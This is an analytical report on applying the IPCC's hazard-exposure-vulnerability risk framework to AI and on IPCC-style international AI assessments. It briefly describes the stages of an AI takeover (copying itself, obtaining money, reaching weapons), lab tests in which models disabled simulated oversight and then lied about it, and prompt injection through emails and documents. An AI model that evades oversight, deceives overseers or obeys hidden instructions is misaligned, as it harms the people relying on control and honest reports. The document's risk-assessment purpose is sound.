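The propeller shows one risk at a time. When Simpson and colleagues searched three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019, they found at least a dozen terms for more complicated cases, such as "cascading" and "systemic". The glossaries defined only two types, compound and emergent risk. The paper reduced the vocabulary to three relationships:

- **Compound:** risks, or the drivers behind them, affect each other, in one direction or both. Heat and drought together damage crops more than either would alone.
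- **Cascade:** one risk sets off several others. Drought kills trees, the dead trees feed wildfires, and the burnt slopes later slide.
- **Aggregate:** independent risks or drivers happen to coincide, such as an earthquake during a wildfire.

Whether two hazards are independent affects how often they coincide. Suppose heavy rain overwhelms a port's drains in 10% of years and a storm surge floods its harbour in 10% of years. If the two are independent, both happen in 1% of years. If half the years with a surge also bring the heavy rain, both happen in 5% of years, which is five times what an engineer who assumed independence would estimate.

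Simpson and colleagues also sorted assessments into three categories of complexity. A category 1 assessment considers one driver for each determinant. For the European heatwave of 2018, it might cover only the heat, the rails' tolerance of heat, how long they were hot, and the use of ships as an alternative. Category 2 adds interactions between drivers. The accompanying drought lowered rivers and restricted shipping, so the alternative to rail was failing too. In Greece, heat, drought and strong wind fed wildfires that killed more than 100 people, and poor coordination of the evacuation made the disaster worse.

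Category 3 covers several interacting risks, as in Cape Town's drought of 2015 to 2018. Officials delayed their response, partly because declaring a disaster was politically risky. As the city of four million approached "day zero", when the taps might run dry, wealthy households bought private water supplies. That threatened the city's income from water bills when the city also risked losing tourists. Earlier planning scenarios had not considered this combination of risks.

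These cases show that interactions matter, but all of them are reconstructions, so they don't show that a category 3 assessment in 2014 would have picked out the threat to water bills from hundreds of other possible chains. Simpson and colleagues accept that assessments may often have to start simple, and suggest scenario exercises where data are missing. The framework is probably most useful as a checklist of connections to look for. The IPCC adopted the framework's vocabulary in its sixth report, where the figure in *Increasingly complex climate-related risks* adapts the paper's scheme.

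### Measuring vulnerability

Engineers can estimate how many houses a metre of water will damage. Measuring how well a community will cope afterwards is much harder, because that depends on savings, health, family ties and trust in officials. Assessors often use proxies such as poverty. But Adamo and colleagues point out that poverty contributes to heat vulnerability, through poor housing or a lack of drinking water, rather than being a vulnerability itself. A poor district with cool houses and good wells could therefore get a misleading score.

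Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. Cardona and colleagues distinguished four approaches to vulnerability, ranging from political economy, which focuses on who holds power and resources, to the IPCC's own 2007 definition. They described an index of "prevalent vulnerability" for countries in the Americas that includes exposure as a component, although they insisted in the same chapter that exposure and vulnerability are distinct.

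The causes of vulnerability are politically sensitive. The 2012 report stated with high confidence that high vulnerability and exposure generally result from "skewed development processes", including failed governance and a lack of livelihoods for the poor. The sixth report added colonialism as a cause. A government may accept that its coast will flood more often and still reject a finding that its own planning put people in danger. The label can also offend the people it describes. Critics have objected to blanket descriptions of women or the elderly as "vulnerable" that don't say what they are vulnerable to, and to portrayals of them as helpless victims.

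An assessor who leaves out vulnerability still makes a judgment about it, because they have to assume what share of homes will be damaged. Ignoring differences between districts means assuming they are all the same, which is usually false and tends to hide the harm to the poorest. A better approach is to name the hazard each time, publish the indicators, and describe in words what they miss. Cardona and colleagues recommended combining numbers with qualitative methods for this reason.

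### Whether the terms need a formal ontology

Adamo and colleagues think the IPCC's definitions are too loose for practical assessments. They compared the definitions with a formal ontology, which specifies precisely what kinds of things a subject contains and how they relate, so that different databases can use a term in the same way. They found, for example, that the IPCC does not make clear what a vulnerability belongs to. Its definition suggests that it belongs to whatever might suffer harm, such as a house. But a river's tendency to overflow also contributes to flood damage, though the flood does the river no lasting harm. They proposed that a vulnerability can belong either to the thing at risk or to something that enables the loss.

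In the flood example, the dike lowers the yearly probability of a flood, so it acts on the hazard. Cardona and colleagues described dikes as reducing exposure. Under the proposal from Adamo and colleagues, a weak riverbank could count as a vulnerability, so strengthening it would reduce vulnerability. Two teams could therefore study the same dike, calculate the same loss, and report that different factors had improved.

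Within a single assessment, the authors can prevent most of this confusion by stating what each number measures and counting each effect once. Formal definitions matter more to someone merging hundreds of assessments, but they only help if people use them. Adamo and colleagues had not yet tested their own definitions with climate researchers, and they cite a review which found that vulnerability studies had rarely adopted the IPCC's recommended concepts well.

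## 2018 to 2026: hazard, exposure and vulnerability applied to AI

Since 2018, several groups of researchers have split AI risks into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. They mostly use the same three terms but disagree about what belongs under each, especially about who or what is exposed. Most of the proposals are conceptual, and none has yet produced measurements like those a flood assessor can get from a map and a survey of houses.

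### From human extinction to the EU AI Act

The first proposal concerned existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most research on these risks focused on hazards, such as an asteroid or a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, thought this too narrow and described existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. They compared the hazard to a killer and the vulnerability to the manner of death, and described exposure as the "reaction surface" where the two meet.

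They argued that a civilisation can collapse slowly, when minor shocks hit a fragile system. Automated cyberattacks, propaganda and job losses might each fall well short of a catastrophe, but together they could erode trust so badly that governments pass rushed laws, stop cooperating, and then fail to contain a pandemic they would otherwise have survived. Research devoted only to aligning a superintelligence would not address this kind of collapse.

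Liu and colleagues also sorted vulnerabilities by their cause. Some come with being human, such as the need for food and air. Others exist because nobody has acted, like the lack of an asteroid defence, or because people built something badly, like the security flaws in widely used computer chips. Some are deliberate, as when an intelligence service conceals a software flaw so it can exploit it later. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a hospital can install a missing update, but it can't fix a flaw that an intelligence service is hiding from the software's maker.

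The categories are loosely defined, however. Liu and colleagues treat superintelligence as a hazard, but their tables also list misaligned AI as a deliberate vulnerability and AI in general as a form of exposure. They count electricity grids as vulnerabilities and energy markets as exposures. Two assessors using these lists could easily put the same system in different categories, or count it twice.

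According to Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, the UN's disaster reduction office published a report in 2023 on hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe if combined with certain vulnerabilities and exposures.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, brought the split to machine learning researchers. They wrote the risk from a given hazard as:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

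"Hazard" here means how severe and how common the source of danger is. The equation is called notional because the multiplication sign only shows that the factors interact.

Hendrycks and Mazeika then matched fields of AI safety research to the factors. Alignment research reduces the hazard by making models less inclined to deceive people or seek power. Monitoring reduces exposure by detecting misuse and hidden behaviour, and robustness research reduces vulnerability by helping systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. All three fields work mainly on the model and the organisation running it, whereas the IPCC uses exposure and vulnerability to describe whoever might suffer the harm. A more robust model does not make a hospital without backups any less vulnerable in the IPCC's sense. They left these wider problems to a fourth field, "systemic safety", which they thought could reduce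 all three factors.

They also proposed a longer version of the equation, which divides the product by the "ability to cope". If people lose control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope may be zero, which would make the risk "limitlessly great". The division reflects the fact that some losses are permanent, but it is a poor way to compare them. If one system design had a 1 in 10 chance of causing an irreversible disaster and another had a 1 in 100,000 chance, both risks would be infinite, even though the second design is much safer. The IPCC's definition of vulnerability already includes a poor capacity to cope, so an assessor who used that definition in the longer equation would count it twice.

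Another measure in the same paper, "nines of reliability", works better for this comparison. A system that avoids failure with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines. The first design has one nine and the second has five. Each extra nine makes failure ten times rarer and, if the risk were constant, would make civilisation last ten times longer on average.

The proposal closest to the IPCC's own scheme concerns the EU AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four categories of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, developed an idea they had first put forward in 2023. Working from drafts of the law, they objected that a system's category depended mostly on its field of use, whatever the circumstances. They took hazard, exposure and vulnerability from the IPCC, added response from Simpson and colleagues, and listed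 the "drivers" behind each factor. One of their examples is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend:

- **Hazard:** an opaque model, outdated or incomplete training data, or a score that doesn't measure what it should.
- **Exposure:** defendants, and legal principles such as equality and the right to a defence.
- **Vulnerability:** ethnicity, poverty and poor education, as well as judges and lawyers who don't understand the software's limits.
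- **Response:** existing safeguards, such as a rule against using postcodes, which can reveal a defendant's ethnicity or social background.

The drivers can reinforce each other. Biased data do more harm where defendants already face discrimination, and the harm may go unnoticed if the model is opaque. By including the response, an assessor can distinguish a system's intrinsic risk from the net risk that remains after safeguards.

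The difficulty with treating legal principles as exposed is that this kind of exposure hardly varies, since equality is at stake in every trial. An assessor who counts defendants can compare a pilot in one court with use across a whole country.

Novelli and colleagues derive likelihood from hazard and response, and severity from hazard, exposure and vulnerability. They then use a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of severity to assign the legal category. The grid places severe but unlikely harms in low risk categories. A "major" harm with a probability of up to 20% counts as only a limited risk, and a "serious" harm in the same band counts as minimal. A model with a 15% chance of enabling an attack with mass casualties would therefore fall in the same category as a chatbot that must tell users it is a machine. Novelli and colleagues accept that others might draw the boundaries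 differently, and anyone assessing frontier AI would need to do so.

They check the resulting category with a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, which weighs the value a system serves against the value it threatens:

Weight = (interference with the value served × its general importance) ÷ (need to protect the threatened value × its general importance)

In the courtroom example, a ban's interference with public safety is severe (16), and the general importance of public safety is 4. The threatened value is the principle that courts punish people only for what they are guilty of, and both its scores are 4. The result is (16 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = 4. Novelli and colleagues accept results from 1 to 4, so the ban stands. If one of the two scores for the threatened principle fell from 4 to 2, the result would be 8 and the ban would be disproportionate. The formula makes the judgement explicit,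 but people still have to judge what the scores should be. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fix compulsory numerical values for EU rights in advance.

In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) took the three components directly from disaster research. They considered the split particularly useful for general-purpose and experimental AI, whose risks are hard to analyse both before and after release. This seems right, because a health ministry can find out which hospitals depend on a general-purpose model even though nobody can list all of the model's uses. Schiaffonati again presented the approach as a way to find possible mitigations in *AI-related Risks*, a talk in Vienna in May 2026.

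*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025), by a group that overlaps with the one behind the EU proposal, keeps the four factors but drops the scores. Under its model, an organisation describes several ways of deploying a system and notes which rights each promotes or harms. In the paper's example, a university uses AI to award scholarships. Asking for students' consent and storing little data protects their privacy. Skipping consent harms privacy, but it promotes social assistance if the university selects by income and rewards merit if it selects by academic record. The university settles these conflicts by argument, and new evidence can overturn the conclusion. This method suits disputes about values but can't show whether a risk has doubled.

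The proposals differ most over what can be exposed or vulnerable:

| Proposal | Typical hazard | What is exposed | What is vulnerable | Added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Misaligned superintelligence | Society and the natural environment | Social, economic, legal and technical systems | None |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | A model that deceives or seeks power | People, property and systems | Anything susceptible to damage, including AI systems | Ability to cope |
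| Novelli and colleagues | Opaque models, biased data, human error | People, goods, rights and values | People, and settings without proper oversight | Response |
| Ferrigno and colleagues | Opaque models, poor training data | Legal principles, or the AI system itself | Individuals and groups, or the system and its users | Response |

The IPCC's framing is the most practical for assessing frontier AI. It treats the exposed and vulnerable parties as those who could suffer harm, so flaws in the model belong under hazard.

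### The Delphi study of 272 experts

These proposals explain how to think about vulnerability to AI but don't measure it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate it. They used the Delphi method, which IPCC authors had adapted for the burning embers diagrams in their land report. Experts answered a survey on their own in September 2025. In October and November they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous comments, and could change their answers. Their earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but may have discouraged changes. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

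The study covered 24 risks from a published taxonomy, the MIT AI Risk Repository. They range from toxic content and fraud to weapons, job losses and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number with relevant expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. They rated three things:

1. **Severity.** They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once on the assumption of no additional safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.
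2. **Vulnerability.** They rated seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable).
3. **Responsibility.** They rated how far each actor was responsible for addressing the risk, also from 1 to 5.

Without additional safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With safeguards, five risks remained above 10%. But "catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy, so an expert who pictured a stock market crash could give the same answer as one who pictured a pandemic. Forecasting tournaments that used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030.

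The seven actors were developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance bodies, users, and "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public subject to AI decisions. Users and affected stakeholders had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Both kinds of developer typically had medians of 3 or 4. Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power and data, had a median of 2 for most risks.

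Information, finance and national security ranked as the most vulnerable sectors. Health care had a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Hotels and restaurants, farming and manufacturing, and the arts had lower ratings, usually 2 or 3.

Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and a large enough share were exactly on it. The paper gives that share as more than 60% in one place and more than 50% in another. By their count, the experts reached consensus on 81% of the actor ratings with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") but only 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). The rule may explain part of this gap. If the median is 5, at least half of the experts must have chosen 5, so the second condition is already close to being met, whereas a median of 3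 doesn't guarantee that half chose 3. But the first condition is harder to meet at the top of the scale, because only 4 and 5 are within one point of 5, while 2, 3 and 4 are all within one point of 3.

The ratings are a reasonable guide to where a government should look first. The experts assigned most of the responsibility to general-purpose developers and governance bodies, and most of the vulnerability to users and the public. Saeri and colleagues point out that this mismatch is normal for aviation or medicines, but those industries have strict standards and liability rules that AI mostly lacks.

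The ratings have a serious drawback as inputs to a risk equation because the study defined vulnerability as exposure and sensitivity combined. A rating of 4 for health care could mean that hospitals use a lot of AI or that they would struggle if it failed. The first problem might call for fewer AI tools and the second for better backups. The study also defined exposure as how much an actor interacts with AI or depends on it, so a hospital that uses no AI counts as having little exposure, even though criminals could use AI to attack it.

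Sector ratings also do not show who would suffer. One participant observed that a bank using a biased lending model is highly vulnerable, but the person refused a loan is extremely vulnerable. The panel may have had a limited view of such people in poorer countries, since 79% of the 211 experts who gave a region were in North America or Europe and two were in Africa.

In research on jobs, "exposure" has another meaning. Labour economists call an occupation exposed if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. Some also consider workers' capacity to adapt, which depends on factors such as their savings and the range of other jobs open to them. This resembles the IPCC's distinction between exposure and vulnerability, because a clerk without savings may be more likely to suffer than an equally exposed programmer who has some. However, AI may make exposed workers more productive instead of replacing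 them, so an assessor would have to estimate how many jobs would disappear before using these figures in a risk assessment.

### An AI-assisted attack on hospitals

An example with invented numbers shows what the split adds to a capability test. A country has 200 hospitals, 120 of which have a security flaw that attackers can reach from the internet. Each year criminals break into 5% of those 120, and each break-in closes the emergency department for 20 days. The expected loss is 0.05 × 120 × 20 = 120 days of emergency care a year.

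A new AI model then makes the criminals twice as successful. The table shows the result with different countermeasures:

| Situation | Yearly chance of a break-in at an exposed hospital | Exposed hospitals | Days closed per break-in | Expected days lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 5% | 120 | 20 | 120 |
| New model, no countermeasures | **10%** | 120 | 20 | 240 |
| The developer blocks half of the additional break-ins | **7.5%** | 120 | 20 | 180 |
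| Half of the exposed hospitals fix the flaw | **10%** | **60** | 20 | 120 |
| All hospitals keep backups and practise working on paper | **10%** | 120 | **8** | 96 |
| Fixes and backups together | **10%** | **60** | **8** | 48 |

Suppose the old model completed 15 of 50 simulated break-ins and the new one completed 30. Testers who evaluate the model without its safeguards will report the same doubling in every row after the first, even though the expected loss in those rows ranges from 48 to 240 days. In the last row, patients are better off than before the model existed.

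The test doesn't fully measure the hazard either. Criminals also need access to the model, a motive, and a way to collect a ransom. If the number of gangs able to launder money limits the number of attacks, a model that scores twice as high may hardly change the risk. The score is still useful because the developer can obtain it before release without outside help. Data on the hospitals would have to come from health ministries, insurers or the hospitals themselves.

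As in the flood example, the average does not show how large the worst loss could be. With the new model and no countermeasures, criminals break into an average of 12 hospitals a year. If the break-ins are spread over the year, ambulances can usually drive to the next hospital. But if all 120 exposed hospitals run the same software, the same average could come from one attack per decade that closes them all, and patients would have nowhere to go. The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used puts "hospitals unable to function" at level 3 of 5, next to 1 to 99 deaths. That may be about right for a few hospitals but is surely too low for 120.

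### Attackers choose their targets

Criminals look for the hospital with the weakest security, so the hazard they pose depends on exposure and vulnerability in a way that a river's does not. Multiplying separate estimates of hazard, exposure and vulnerability can therefore give the wrong estimate of risk.

In the fourth row of the table, half of the exposed hospitals fix the flaw and the expected loss falls from 240 days to 120. This assumes that criminals do not replace the targets they lose. If they attack the other 60 hospitals instead, they still break into 12 a year and the country still loses 240 days, but the unfixed hospitals suffer more of the attacks. Criminals might also move on to schools, and an assessment that covers only hospitals would miss that harm.

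Hendrycks and Mazeika call this kind of danger a threat, which they define as a hazard "with intent to exploit a vulnerability". Their equation treats threats like any other hazard, though, so the assessor has to model the attackers' choices separately. A simple way is to calculate the loss twice, once with no displacement and once with complete displacement, and report the range, which here would be 120 to 240 days.

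This also helps compare countermeasures. If every hospital keeps backups, the loss falls to 96 days whichever hospitals the criminals attack. It may fall further, because a hospital that can restore its own records has less reason to pay a ransom, which makes attacks less profitable.

Automation could make the objection less important. Displacement happens when criminals have only enough staff for a limited number of attacks and must choose among targets. If AI let them attack every reachable hospital at once, fixing 60 hospitals would no longer divert attacks to the rest. The chance of a break-in would probably be much higher, but the simple product would be more accurate.

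### One model can change every factor

The same AI model can also be part of both the hazard and the exposure. Suppose that 30 of the 60 hospitals that fixed the flaw install an AI assistant that reads incoming email and can open patient records. Attackers can hide instructions for the assistant in an email, so these hospitals are exposed again. With backups in place, the expected loss rises from 48 days to 0.10 × 90 × 8 = 72 days. If the criminals used the same model to write the emails, it isn't obvious whether to count the model under hazard or exposure.

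Assessors can avoid this confusion by classifying what the model does instead of the model itself. Its help to criminals belongs under hazard, and its connection to patient records belongs under exposure. The developer can address the first by having the model refuse malicious requests, and the hospital can address the second by limiting which records the model may open. The lists by Liu and colleagues are hard to apply partly because they place "AI" as a whole under several headings.

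A related objection is that releasing a model changes all three factors at once, much as a dike changes where people build. In the hospital example, the release doubles the chance of a break-in to 10%. Hospitals also use the model to find and fix their own flaws, so the number exposed falls from 120 to 90. But staff who rely on it get less practice at working without computers, so each closure lasts 25 days instead of 20. The expected loss is 0.10 × 90 × 25 = 225 days. An assessor who changed only the chance of a break-in would have reported 240 days, which is close only because the other two changes nearly cancel out.

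As with the dike, assessors have to estimate all three factors for each way of releasing the model. Ferrigno and colleagues recommend comparing deployment scenarios in a similar way to assess risks to rights. One way to release the model is to give hospitals and software companies access some months before the public. During this time the break-in rate would still be 5%, but only 90 hospitals would be exposed. If closures still lasted 20 days, the loss would run at 90 days a year, below the original 120.

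The larger problem is that surveys are slow. The Delphi study finished collecting answers in November 2025 and appeared in June 2026. A national survey of hospital security could take longer, and developers might release several models in the meantime. It would be more realistic to maintain a regularly updated dataset on exposed sectors than to start a new survey for each model. Hospitals' backups change much more slowly than AI models, so even a survey from the previous year would be better than none.

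### When everyone is exposed

Exposure and vulnerability seem to add nothing to the assessment of a scenario where an AI system escapes human control and kills everyone. Everyone is exposed and nobody can recover, so both factors are at their maximum and only the hazard can vary. Liu and colleagues concede that the two factors may be irrelevant for a small group of extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable.

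They don't think most existential risks are like that, and a takeover by AI may not be either. Unlike an exploding star, an AI system would have to go through several stages, such as copying itself to other computers, obtaining money, and gaining access to laboratories or weapons. People can make each stage harder by limiting the system's permissions, separating critical networks from the internet, and requiring human approval for dangerous orders of DNA. Hendrycks and Mazeika list several principles from safety engineering, including giving every agent only the permissions it needs and layering independent defences.

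Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a misaligned system has a 1 in 100 chance of trying to take control. If it tries, it has a 1 in 5 chance of reaching the critical systems it needs, and if it reaches them, there is a 1 in 2 chance that the remaining defences fail. The overall chance is 1 in 1,000. An assessor who assumed that everyone was fully exposed and vulnerable would put it at 1 in 100 and see no benefit in protecting the critical systems.

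This reply works only if the stages are obstacles. A system much more capable than its human opponents could look for the weakest defence, as criminals look for the weakest hospital, and the probabilities of 1 in 5 and 1 in 2 might then both be close to 1. Nobody has good data on these probabilities. The stages also differ from exposure in the IPCC's sense, which concerns where people and their assets are. An engineer would more naturally draw the stages as a chain of events.

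Splitting risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability is therefore most useful for misuse and accidents, where the harm depends heavily on who is exposed and how well they can cope. For loss of control, an assessor would do better to describe the chain of events directly than to score exposure and vulnerability at 5 out of 5, because every model would get the same scores.

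## 2023 to 2026: international AI reports modelled on the IPCC

While researchers adapted the IPCC's definition of risk, governments were more interested in copying the institution. Since 2023 they have set up two international assessments of AI, the International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the United Nations. Both review research for policymakers without recommending policies, as the IPCC does, but they describe uncertainty mostly in ordinary words with no fixed meanings.

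### From an "IPCC for AI" to two reports

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a body like the IPCC to advise governments on AI. A month later Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a similar proposal in the *Financial Times*. In November governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park backed a shared report on the science, and the UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The report's guiding principles drew on the practice of bodies such as the IPCC, according to the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*.

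The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, and over 100 experts contributed. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but cannot veto anything. AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also reviewed the second edition. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, had an expert on the original advisory panel but is not among the countries listed in the second edition.

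The chair makes the final decisions on the text. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition, which allowed advisers who still disagreed at the end to have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government (2025) has agreed to provide the secretariat until the report has a permanent international host.

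An advisory group to the Secretary-General proposed the UN panel in 2024, and the General Assembly created it in August 2025. More than 2,600 people applied to join, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 of them from a list drawn up by the Secretary-General. The members serve as individuals. In March they elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Each year the panel must report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI and present the findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

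The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Dialogue. Ressa said in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report* that the members had written it in about a month and a half.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | More than 30 writers under a chair | 40 appointed experts |
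| Role of governments | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members |
| Who settles the wording | Authors and governments together | The chair | The members, by "broad consensus" |
| New edition | Every five to seven years | About every year | Every year |
| How it states uncertainty | Two published scales | Ordinary words, with some numerical forecasts | Ordinary words, with a list of evidence gaps |

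The two AI reports are not independent. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, two of the UN panel's members were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly. If both reach the same conclusion, that should count as somewhat stronger evidence than one report alone, but weaker than agreement between two independent reports.

### The Safety Report on loss of control

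The 2024 principles require the authors to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree, but contain no scale for either. The 2026 edition doesn't introduce one at the start, and its long glossary has no entry for "confidence" or "likelihood". The glossary defines "hazard" as any event or activity that could cause harm, which is close to the IPCC's meaning.

Terms such as "likely" therefore have their everyday meanings. Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". In an IPCC report, "likely" would mean a probability of at least 66%. Here it could mean 60% or 95%, and "a wide range" is so vague that the prediction could hardly turn out false. In 2010, the InterAcademy Council made the same criticism of the IPCC's vaguer findings.

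Bengio and colleagues define loss of control, the hardest case, as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They report that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts think it implausible, while others think it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because the consequences could be so severe. Their section gives neither probabilities nor the number of experts who hold each view.

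The two views might not conflict. Suppose two experts both put the chance of losing control at 1%. The first calls this implausible, and the second thinks a 1% chance of human extinction deserves a lot of attention. They agree about the likelihood and disagree about what to do, but a reader of the Safety Report would place them on opposite sides of a scientific dispute.

The explanation of the disagreement is more useful. Bengio and colleagues trace it to three questions: whether AI systems will become capable of undermining human control, whether they will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy them where they have the opportunity. The section then reviews the evidence on each question. In laboratory tests, for example, models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but they couldn't yet carry out all the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers.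 Unlike a label such as "low confidence", this breakdown lets readers see which new results would change whose minds.

IPCC authors following the 2010 guidance would probably have rated this finding "limited evidence, low agreement" and given no likelihood, which is roughly what the Safety Report says in prose. The benefit would come from rating the other risks the same way, because a minister could then see at a glance that the evidence on AI-assisted fraud is much stronger than the evidence on loss of control. The Safety Report acknowledges that the evidence is uneven, but readers have to work out the differences chapter by chapter.

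### Forecasts with numbers, scenarios without

The Safety Report is more precise about future capabilities, because researchers had surveyed forecasters. One question was whether AI progress would speed up enough to fit six years of advances, like those from 2018 to 2024, into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, and "superforecasters", generalists with good forecasting records, gave 8%. These figures show which groups disagree and by how much. A similar pair of figures for loss of control would have been more informative than "varies greatly", even if neither were very reliable.

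Numbers also let readers check a forecast, which they couldn't do with a forecast of "continued improvement". Experts in another survey gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027, and a 50% chance that it would solve 75% by 2030. The UN panel reported a top score of 88% in 2026 on the test's first three levels. The result came about four years early, which is a reason to suspect that the experts' other forecasts were too cautious as well. One surprise doesn't prove that they were badly calibrated, though, since half of all outcomes should beat a median forecast.

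The Safety Report uses four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and note that experts disagree about which is most likely. A government can test a plan against each scenario, as planners do under deep uncertainty. But it cannot prepare equally for all four, and the scenarios come without even rough probabilities. By July the UN panel had found that progress had not slowed and might be accelerating. That counts against the first two scenarios, but without earlier probabilities nobody can work out by how much.

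### What readers cannot tell from the UN report

The UN panel's mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. Its preliminary report does not define a scale for confidence or likelihood, which makes several important findings hard to interpret.

The panel writes that the risk of losing control of AI systems "grows significantly" as they gain more freedom to act. This could describe a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or from 5% to 30%. The passage also doesn't mention that experts disagree about the likelihood, although the Safety Report had stressed this disagreement five months earlier under the same chair. Readers of both can't tell whether the evidence had become stronger or a different group had chosen different words.

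The panel also lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw "confident scientific conclusions". The seven examples include AI's effects on jobs and the environment, and the risk that terrorists or criminals use it to make biological weapons. In effect, the list is a scale with two levels, on it or off it. Loss of control is not on the list, so a reader might reasonably conclude that the science on it is more settled than the science on jobs, which the panel surely didn't mean.

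The panel describes the global South as "disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse risks" because it has less capacity to cope. The only source the panel cites for this is a paper about a multilingual data set of cultural stereotypes, which covers neither misuse nor the capacity to cope. This may be a numbering error. The claim is plausible, but readers cannot check it from the citation. The IPCC asks its authors for traceable accounts to prevent this kind of gap.

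Later in the report the panel calls the same countries "disproportionately exposed due to structural vulnerabilities", which conflates exposure and vulnerability, two terms that the IPCC separates. The panel found that people in the global South use AI much less than people in the North, so they are probably less exposed to bad medical advice from chatbots. They can still be exposed to criminals who use AI, as in the panel's example of a mobile money scam in East Africa. Safer chatbots would do little about such scams, which need separate measures such as better fraud checks.

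Some figures give only the top of a range. For example, attackers who hid instructions in documents tricked AI coding agents into running malicious commands in "up to 84%" of attempts, so the typical rate could be 80% or 10%.

The panel handles economics much better. It gives forecasts of AI's effect on productivity that differ by a factor of about ten, along with their assumptions and the median from a large survey of economists and other experts. It also reports that most of the disagreement in that survey was about how the economy would absorb AI rather than how fast AI would advance. On jobs, it cites both an American study that found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young workers in exposed occupations and Danish data that showed almost no effect. So even without a formal scale, the panel can show disagreement clearly when researchers have measured it.

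Ressa told journalists that the findings were "the minimum we all agree on", although according to the printed disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point. Both could be true of the report as a whole, but nobody outside the panel can tell which findings all 40 members supported and which a few opposed.

### Whether governments should approve the findings

Governments that approve an IPCC summary line by line find it harder to reject the findings later. But the negotiation is slow, and delegates have used the calibrated terms as bargaining tools. Other models are available. The United Nations University (2025) pointed out that scientific consensus bodies for subjects from nuclear energy to biodiversity vary widely in structure and formality.

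Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a compromise before the General Assembly settled the panel's design. Independent experts would write the report. A council of 40 member states would then try to approve it by consensus, but could approve it by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. The states could change the experts' wording only with the same majority, and any state could record its dissent in a footnote.

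With 40 states voting, changing a sentence would take 27 votes, so one or two governments could not weaken a finding as they can under consensus. However, 14 states together could block the whole report. Readers would also need to interpret the dissents in the footnotes carefully, since these may reflect a government's interests more than the evidence. Morse and colleagues dealt with scientific disagreement separately, by asking the experts to include every credible position.

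The General Assembly rejected a council of this kind. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. He warns that scientists completely cut off from governments may produce findings that governments ignore.

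This is a real danger, but approval would not necessarily remove it. Governments have approved IPCC findings for decades and often failed to act on them. For AI, the stronger argument against line-by-line approval is the time it takes.

### Six years or one

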